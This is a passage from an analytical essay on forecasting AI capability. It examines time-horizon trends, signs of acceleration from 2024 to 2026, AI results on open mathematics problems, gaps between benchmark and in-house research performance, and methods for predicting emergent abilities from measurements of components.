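A smooth index can rule out a simultaneous jump on most of its tasks, but only for the period it covers and the kinds of task it includes. The number of tasks also matters. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that frontier progress that year was between horizons of one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. If an agent always or never solves each of them, its success rate in that range can only move in steps of about 7 percentage points, which the fitted curve smooths over. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, warned in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

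For a single task, the gentle curve mainly reflects uncertainty about when the task will become possible. With a slope of 0.8 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the predicted chance of success takes about 28 months to rise from 10% to 90%. The agent's actual success rate on the task may rise that much in 16 months, or in about eight if Zhao's steeper estimate is right. When the chance predicted from the index is 50%, the agent may already succeed nearly every time or still fail nearly every time.

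Running the agent on the actual task is more informative, but it may take more attempts than people expect. After six failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is still 39%. It takes about 30 failures in a row to bring that limit below 10%.

A company that gives an agent hundreds of unrelated tasks will see progress closer to the average, with the agent succeeding at a few more tasks each month. But if the agent has been failing at most of them because it cannot handle the company's file system, it could start succeeding at all of those in the same week.

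## What the record of AI progress since 2023 shows

An average over many tasks hides jumps on single tasks, but it should still reveal a change in the overall pace of progress. The main indexes of AI capability began rising faster in about 2024, when developers started to release reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The indexes have risen quickly but fairly steadily since then. In 2026, the rate at which AI solved famous mathematics problems rose far more abruptly than the indexes did. Figures from inside AI companies that year, however, suggested that agents were much less capable at everyday research work than benchmarks implied.

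### Epoch AI's search for a break

The research institute Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), looked for a break in the trend of four measures of progress. Two were its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI also built an index of mathematical ability from several sets of competition and research-level problems, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks.

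It then fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Pace of progress it implies |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Constant, but with separate lines for reasoning models and other models |
| Broken line | Constant, or with one change of pace at whatever date fits best |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Increases, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Increases by the same amount each year |
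| Power law | Increases at a rate that depends on the fitted exponent |
| Exponential | Increases by the same proportion each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early results, used it to predict later ones, then added another result and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months. A company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster, so Epoch AI also checked that its conclusions held for different selections of models, such as only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

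Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index taken together. Reasoning models showed a one-off rise over other models and then improved two to three times as fast. For WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions.

This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence of a sudden break. On any one of the three measures, several of the steadily accelerating curves did about as well as the split, so the pace may have increased gradually. The split also depends on knowing which models are reasoning models. Nobody could have fitted the second line before developers released any, so its success doesn't show that the change was predictable.

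The WeirdML result could mean that the speed-up was limited to certain kinds of work. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could also have missed a speed-up. The other three measures draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check automatically.

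### A new method or a threshold

Within a few months, developers used more computation when models answered questions, relied more on reinforcement learning in training, and had models write out their reasoning. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes.

In all of them, developers changed how they trained and ran the component, as DeepSeek did when it added written reasoning. The arguments that smooth progress can produce jumps describe a different case, in which a slightly better component makes the whole system go from failing to succeeding.

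However, the new method may have worked only because its components were already good enough. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that a model already produces some of the time, and Shin and colleagues found that their small model learned nothing from a task it never completed. Earlier, prompting models to write out their steps had helped only those trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Ordinary language models may therefore have improved smoothly until training them to reason began to help. Researchers could test this by training a series of older, weaker models in the same way, to see whether the benefit shrinks gradually or disappears below some level. The Epoch AI study compares finished models, so it cannot show which of these happens.

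Scaling up reinforcement learning did not immediately produce another leap. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that progress in 2025 could be very fast, with time horizons reaching about eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Writing that month, he saw no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. He estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He added that the data would also fit a single rise when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

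### Time horizons from 2025 to 2026

Later measurements make a return to the old pace unlikely. At the end of January 2026, METR revised its time horizon estimates using a larger collection of tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that measuring stronger models required longer tasks, because most of the original ones had taken people eight hours or less. On the new collection, time horizons doubled about every four months among models from 2024 and 2025, and about every three months among those from 2025 alone.

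In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth per year, compared with 3.3-fold growth at the older pace of doubling every seven months. At the older pace, the horizon of about one hour in March 2025 would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026.

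Part of the earlier speed-up may come from the tasks used to measure it. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so the leading models crossed that range at about the time progress seemed to accelerate. But horizons have kept growing fast well beyond 30 minutes.

A jump or pause within the faster trend would be hard to see. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task collection it was using in May 2026. Cotra counted only 19 tasks in that collection that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, and four reliably.

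Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of about 12 hours was 2.4 times that of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given a factor of only 1.6, or a horizon of about eight hours. Eight hours is well within the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, so the apparent jump could be measurement error. The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November was little more than one doubling in nine months, which looks like a slowdown. But if the true figure for February was 5.3 hours, there were 2.3 doublings, close to the trend. The November figure also comes from different tasks, which makes the comparison rougher.

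The long-run doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human task times, which METR's method treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task seem twice as long doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

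Cotra describes how time horizons could still rise faster than the trend. People can hardly divide a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but they can divide a month-long software project, and they nearly always divide one that takes years. If agents become reliable at tasks of about 80 hours, some could manage a project while others worked on its parts, and the team might make continuous progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will work completely, because dividing a project well requires understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project well enough might take two months.

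### The Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2026

The best score on the ECI also rose faster in 2026. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, which would have taken it from 150 to about 167 or 168 in the 15 months after GPT-5. Fable 5.2 was therefore five to six months ahead of that trend. Within days, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it, so the high score was not limited to one company.

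AI's contribution to research may explain part of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI's work on research and development probably caused most of the acceleration. If so, gradual improvements in AI systems have begun to help developers improve every component faster, an effect that a fixed formula such as *p*ⁿ leaves out.

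Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

### Open problems in mathematics

The change of pace in mathematics was much larger than twofold. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The annualized rate was 16 times the previous record and at least 68 times the earlier average.

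AI's recent series of mathematical results began with more obscure questions. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains a website that collects more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve one of them in January 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's well-known conjecture about unit distances between points in the plane. By the summer, some mathematicians were calling the change in AI's mathematical ability a phase transition. OpenAI released results on 372 problems in October, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

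### Why so many problems fell at once

Steady improvement in an AI's ability can produce a sudden jump in the number of problems it solves if many of them require about the same level of ability. This is especially likely with open problems. Ordinary benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so scores rise over years. Mathematicians solve the easier open problems first, so an AI weaker than the best mathematicians will solve almost none of the famous ones that remain, however fast it is improving. That number will start to rise only when the AI overtakes those mathematicians.

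Suppose an AI's ability increases by the same amount every month, and the difficulties of 100 open problems are spread evenly over the 18 months of progress after it overtakes the best mathematicians. The number of problems it has solved stays at zero for years, then reaches 33 six months after the AI overtakes them and 100 at 18 months. The curve has a sharp corner where it leaves zero, though the AI's ability was increasing at the same rate as before.

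The order of events fits this explanation, since some neglected problems are easier than famous ones and should be solved first. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* also described steady progress from struggling with high-school mathematics in mid-2024 to solving problems for top experts by the end of 2025, and concluded from this that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved.

The solutions do not seem to depend on a single new technique either. If models had only become good at finding counterexamples, most of their results would be disproofs, but djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

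More effort and better methods certainly contributed. According to Quanta Magazine, the large AI companies took up the Erdős problems as a benchmark only in early 2026. Barreto and Price had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as an easier one. Price also gave each proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, repeating this until the solution seemed to work. Both techniques got better results from an existing model, as did the added sentence that made Qwen3-32B find the working division tool.

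Three large attempts help separate the number of problems tried from the success rate. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tried 700 Erdős problems in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They settled 13, mostly by finding forgotten solutions in old papers, and Quanta Magazine counts four as new. A separate Google DeepMind team tried 353 in May. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and classed 63% of the 372 results, or about 234, as full solutions.

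| Attempt in 2026 | Problems tried | New full solutions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | about 234 | 5.9% |

Between January and October, the number of solutions rose about 58-fold. The number of problems tried rose less than sixfold, and the success rate rose tenfold. This breakdown is rough because the lists and the companies differ. But OpenAI's list consisted of major open problems, which were probably harder on average, so the table may understate the improvement in ability.

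Spending per problem was roughly similar, so it does not explain the higher success rate. The DeepMind team spent a few hundred dollars per problem, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's results took about three hours of ordinary computation on average, which Leech and colleagues point out is too little for the huge teams of agents used in some earlier work. Most of the October results therefore came from a better model, so they are weak evidence that combining many components produces jumps.

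A direct test would give an older model the same 4,000 problems, with the same prompts and computation. Outsiders cannot run this test because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

The count also includes only complete solutions, so it may miss years of steady progress on individual proof steps. Such progress would fit well with a threshold.

However, counting published partial results would not make the curve much smoother. OpenAI classed another 27% of its results as solutions to special cases. Including these raises the October total from about 234 to 335, a small change compared with a 58-fold rise.

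The Riemann hypothesis is a good example because progress on it can be measured on a continuous scale. It concerns the zeros of a function that determines how prime numbers are spaced. These zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in slivers along the edges, which become ever narrower farther up the strip. One of OpenAI's October papers ruled them out in the outer quarter of the strip, and less than seven weeks later Alpöge's proof ruled them out everywhere except the centre line. Even measured by the share of the strip known to have no zeros, progress was very abrupt.

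The best explanation for most of the rise is therefore that ability improved and crossed a common threshold, while more attempts multiplied the count several times. Ability need not have improved steadily. The faster progress in the ECI and at Anthropic would have brought more problems within reach in the same six months.

### Real work inside AI companies

The evidence differs for work that computers cannot easily check, such as the tasks requiring judgement that METR's November update also included. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

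OpenAI has published two reports on agents in its own research. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported that agents were succeeding more often and on more complex tasks, but it expected overall progress to lag behind these gains because research has many other bottlenecks.

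In November, OpenAI published the sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Summarizing its main figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

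Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such figures with benchmark horizons by converting ECI scores into the 80% time horizons that METR's trend would predict. For the same models, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google, which he takes from Google's description of its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the predicted horizon is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

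The gap is much smaller at a success rate of 50%. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon on real research work was probably between two and three hours. The longest horizon Kinniment and colleagues measured was 27 hours, about ten times as long.

Requiring high success rates exaggerates the gap if some real tasks are impossible, an objection that Naam addresses. Suppose 15% of the tasks are impossible because, for example, the data are missing or the idea is wrong. To reach 80% overall, an agent then has to succeed on 94% of the rest. Raising the required success rate from 80% to 94% quadruples the odds of success, as does raising it from 50% to 80%. On METR's curve, both changes shorten the horizon by the same factor, which was about four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The impossible tasks would therefore cut such a model's 80% horizon to about a quarter, though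 the model is no less capable.

The human times may also differ, because METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, and an experienced employee could often do it faster. A task that counts as two hours in METR's collection might count as one inside a company. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. A large gap is therefore unsurprising, and some of it reflects real weaknesses in the agents.

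A constant gap would delay progress on real work without making it more gradual. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap would delay it by about a year, and a 133-fold gap by just over two years. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon increased much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, success on typical real work will rise more slowly than benchmarks suggest. But four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed. As agents improve, researchers give them harder work, which can hold down the success rate even at the same task length.

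The uneven results inside OpenAI also mean that success rates on larger projects could jump. Suppose a project needs one successful check on a training run and one complex piece of inference code. At the reported success rates of 79% and 25%, agents would complete the whole project 20% of the time if failures were independent. If their success rate on the code rose to 79%, they would complete the project 62% of the time, even with no improvement on the checks.

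## Whether a jump can be forecast from measurements of the components

A steep rise in combined capability can be predictable from measurements of the components. Anyone who had OpenAI's success rates for checks on training runs and for complex code could have calculated how much a project that needs both would gain from better coding. Forecasting when the gain will arrive is harder, because it requires predicting how good each component will be by a given date and knowing how the components' success rates combine. If a forecast of end-to-end success is wrong, that result alone doesn't show whether the error was in the predictions for the components or in the assumption about how they combine.

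### How measurement errors grow

Suppose a system has to get 100 steps right in a row. A developer tests 1,500 steps and finds that 99% are correct. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 98.5% to 99.5% for the per-step accuracy. The system would complete the task 22% of the time at the lower end and 61% at the upper end. In general, a small relative error in the per-step accuracy *p* becomes a relative error about *n* times as large in *p*ⁿ, the chance of getting *n* steps right in a row.

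Predicting the success rate to within 5 percentage points would require testing about 21,000 single steps. The developer could get the same precision from about 360 runs of the whole task, which is at most 36,000 steps, so testing single steps saves little work at this stage. Single-step testing is most useful earlier, when the system fails nearly every run.

The uncertainty is smaller when measured in time. Error rates of 1.5% and 0.5% differ by a factor of three, or 1.6 halvings. If errors halve every 3.6 months, going from the higher rate to the lower takes less than six months. The developer may not know whether the system will succeed 22% or 61% of the time, but can still predict to within a few months when it will pass 50%.

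More testing reduces only the random error in a forecast. If steps fail more often in long runs than in short tests, running more short tests makes the forecast more precise but does not correct its overestimate of success in long runs.

### Measuring success rates close to zero

Small models often score zero on a hard task, which leaves a forecaster nothing to extrapolate. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimates their success rates by sampling answers until one or two pass an automatic test, then dividing the number of passes by the number of answers. A model that needs 50,000 answers to pass once has an estimated success rate of 0.002%. The paper limits sampling to about 100,000 answers per question.

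They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. For the success rate of a model with *N* parameters on a whole task, they derived a formula much like the one that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used for single tokens:

success rate ≈ exp(−*c* × *N*^(−α)),

where *c* and α are positive constants for the task. In this formula −ln(success), which adds up across the steps of a task, falls by the same proportion with every doubling of model size. Hu and colleagues fitted the constants to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of the largest. On a set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. Predictions for the second series were less exact. On a task of naming films from emojis, they predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%.

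The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next, and none of these scores exceeded 6%, so the experiment did not test the steep part of the curve. In five of eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, success grew faster than the formula allows. The other three had too few measurable results.

Two of their theorems are relevant to combined systems. If every step of a task follows the formula but some steps improve more slowly than others, the whole task improves at a decreasing rate, because the slowest step increasingly limits it. If a model has several ways to solve a task and the best one determines the result, improvement speeds up when a faster-improving way overtakes the others. An orchestrator that starts using a tool fits the second theorem, so a forecast extrapolated from its results without the tool would be too low.

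Repeated sampling is also expensive for agents. If each run costs $1 and one in 10,000 succeeds, a success costs $10,000 on average. The automatic test must also almost never accept a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues had to remove films whose titles are common words, such as "it", because a random guess could match them.

### Fine-tuning weaker models

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tried to predict when models would begin to do better than guessing at a task. Its method relies on the fact that weaker models can beat guessing if they are fine-tuned on examples of the task, and that more examples let still weaker models do so.

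They took saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, each with a known loss, and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data. For each number of examples *D*, they estimated the loss *E* at which scores start to rise, using the formula

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (ln *D*)^α + *C*.

Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

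Snell and colleagues tested their predictions on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four sets of questions, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. The method worked with about a quarter of the training compute needed for the jump on two of the sets, and with about half on the other two. In the invented laboratory, where compute grows tenfold a year, a factor of four would give about seven months' warning. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4, which extrapolated across a 1,000-fold increase in compute but concerned abilities that smaller models already had.

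Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for difficult programming problems, on which every Llama 2 model scored below 0.2%. They expected scores to start rising at about 325 billion parameters, with an interval of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so nobody could check the forecast. The method predicts only where a rise starts. Snell and colleagues also caution that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

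### Predicting agents from general ability

A forecaster can also use general test scores instead of measurements of the components. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark results for 77 models. Three weighted combinations of the scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. They then used weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating these combinations to the score they wanted to predict, and extended the curve to stronger models.

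On two agent benchmarks, the curve accurately predicted the scores of models such as GPT-4 from those of much weaker ones. Programming ability carried a large weight in both. But Ruan and colleagues held out only the top tenth of the models, so this result depends on very few predictions. In May 2024 they also registered forecasts for future models. Four months later, these agreed well with the results of new models, including one with 405 billion parameters, on tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words.

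Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted benchmark scores for future dates. They extrapolated the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and converted the predicted ratings into benchmark scores. In tests on past data, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates.

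"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that in January 2026, agents with a simple scaffold (the program that gives a model its prompts and tools) would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and agents with the best scaffolds would solve 87%. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. The paper warned that both might be too low, because nearly all its data came from before reasoning models.

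### Why some scores resist prediction

Later work suggests that such successes are less typical than they seemed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalysed data from two earlier studies and found no predictable relation between loss and score for most tasks. Where there was one, changing the experimental setup could make it disappear. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, reports that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably and concludes that better metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it.

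The link Du and colleagues found between loss and ability is more dependable. According to the review, it also holds across architectures if the training text is the same. Forecasts based on loss should therefore work best within one series of models and worst when the training changes.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Even a perfect forecast that a model will give the correct option a probability of 40% doesn't determine whether it will answer correctly. It will if three wrong options have 20% each, but not if one wrong option has the whole 60%.

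Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because shifting probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only when one of them is about as probable as the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, but that for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of a wrong one could vary by several orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but don't know whether this would be accurate enough.

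Voting has the same difficulty. A developer who knows only that single answers are right 40% of the time cannot tell whether a vote among many answers will nearly always be right or nearly always wrong, because that depends on whether the wrong answers match.

### What tests of the components miss

Testing components separately does not show whether they fail on the same tasks. Suppose a system completes a task only if all ten of its components succeed, and each component succeeds on 90% of tasks. If their failures are independent, the system succeeds on about 35% of tasks. If they all fail on the same tasks, it succeeds on 90%. If no two ever fail on the same task, every task has one failure and the system never succeeds.

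Shared failures help in that example but do harm when one component checks another. Suppose a coding model gets 10% of its jobs wrong, and a checker misses 10% of wrong results in a separate test. If their errors are independent, 1% of jobs end with an undetected error. If the checker runs on the same model and shares its misconceptions, the figure could be as high as 10%. To measure the actual rate, developers have to run both components on the same tasks and record how often they fail together.

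Component tests are also a poor guide to how well an orchestrator uses its components. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold for the same model got 62.2%. They forecast that scores would reach 90% in March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with a simple one, so a forecaster who predicted the model's progress correctly but assumed the wrong scaffold could still be off by nearly two years.

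Kim and colleagues came closer to using measurements to predict how combined systems perform. Their regression explained little of the variation in scores, but it identified the best arrangement of agents for 87% of the configurations held out from fitting. A developer can therefore use it to choose between designs, even when it cannot predict how well the chosen design will perform. Some of its inputs, such as the amount by which a team multiplies errors, come from running the whole team, so the regression does not forecast from the components alone.

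### How recent forecasts have done

On 24 October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) and the public had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* rates forecasts for the end of 2025 more favourably.

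| Measure and target date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
| Cybench, January 2026 | 66% (Pimpale and colleagues, best scaffolds) | 82% by the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
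| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |

Forecasters did better on some other measures. Todd expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach six hours by the end of 2026, and in October that forecast looked on track. But most of the forecasting panel he had joined expected three hours, which models reached in April.

Todd gives two main reasons for his early misses. In early 2025, he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a figure between the old pace and the new. This was an error about how fast the components would improve. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, with steady exponential progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This is closer to an error about combination, since it concerns how steady improvement translates into the final score.

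The second reason can explain little of the FrontierMath miss. The best score rose from 24% at the start of 2025 to 40.7% at the end. The same percentage-point gain in 2026 would have brought it to 57%, and an S-shaped curve through the same two scores gives 60%. Both are far below the actual 94%. Either models improved faster in 2026, or many of the remaining problems needed about the same level of ability, so models became able to solve them at about the same time. The benchmark scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

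Forecasts about open mathematical problems were off by much more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Alpöge, working with Claude models, proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. He misjudged both how well skill at one kind of task carries over to another and how fast AI would improve.

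### A test that would separate the errors

Forecasters can separate errors about the components from errors about how they combine if they record predictions for the components as well as for the whole. Suppose someone predicts that a model will reach 99% accuracy per step by December and that the system will therefore complete 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99^100). In December the model's accuracy is 99.5%, and the system completes 75%. Putting the actual accuracy into the formula gives 61%, so 24 points of the 38-point miss come from underestimating the component's progress and 14 from the formula. If the system had instead completed 37%, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast for the whole would have looked correct.

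Waiting for new models makes testing forecasts slow, and laboratories usually change several components at once. A controlled test would upgrade one component in small steps and keep everything else fixed, including the prompts, tools and computing budget. For the Oslo system, researchers could use 20 saved versions of an orchestrator from a single training run. They would first measure how often each version handles a call correctly within full-length tasks, given that the earlier steps went right. Next, they would run the whole system with only the five weakest versions, one at a time, and fit several competing formulas to the results, such as one that multiplies the success rates of the steps, one with a threshold for tool use, and a simple trend line.

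Before running the other 15 versions, the researchers would publish each formula's predictions, with intervals. Because they already know the orchestrator's accuracy for every version, a prediction that missed by more than sampling error would show that the formula was wrong about how the components combine. To test predictions of how fast accuracy improves, they would separately forecast the later versions' accuracy before anyone measured it. They would need about 360 tasks per version to measure middling success rates to within 5 percentage points, and several training runs to make sure that a jump was not due to one random seed.

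They would then repeat the test with the coding model, and finally upgrade both components together. In the example of the report on European winters, halving the coding model's errors raises success from 20% to 33%, and halving the orchestrator's raises it to 25%. The multiplication formula predicts 42% when both are halved. A result far from 42% would mean that the components interact in a way the formula leaves out.

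*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether the emergence of a single ability could be forecast in small models. The ability was continuing a repeated sequence, and the warning sign was an attention pattern focused on the previous token. In 30 training runs that differed only in the random seed, the pattern appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

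Howe publicly committed to the forecasting rule before testing it on new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. The rule failed when Howe halved the learning rate or the amount of data per step, because either change more than doubled the gap between the warning sign and the jump. But the warning sign still came about 84% of the way to the jump, and a new rule based on that proportion predicted the jump correctly in all five runs of a further test.

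Howe also included runs in which the ability could not develop. In one artificial language, the attention pattern was useful for another purpose, and the original rule gave a false alarm in all ten such runs. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in the model's behaviour. A test of combined systems needs similar controls, such as a tool that returns random results, because a component can improve without giving the whole system a new ability.

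Even a successful test would cover only the kinds of upgrade it included. A formula fitted to orchestrators that answer directly might fail for one that reasons in writing. The forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues have the same limitation, since they relied on models that came before those that reason in writing.
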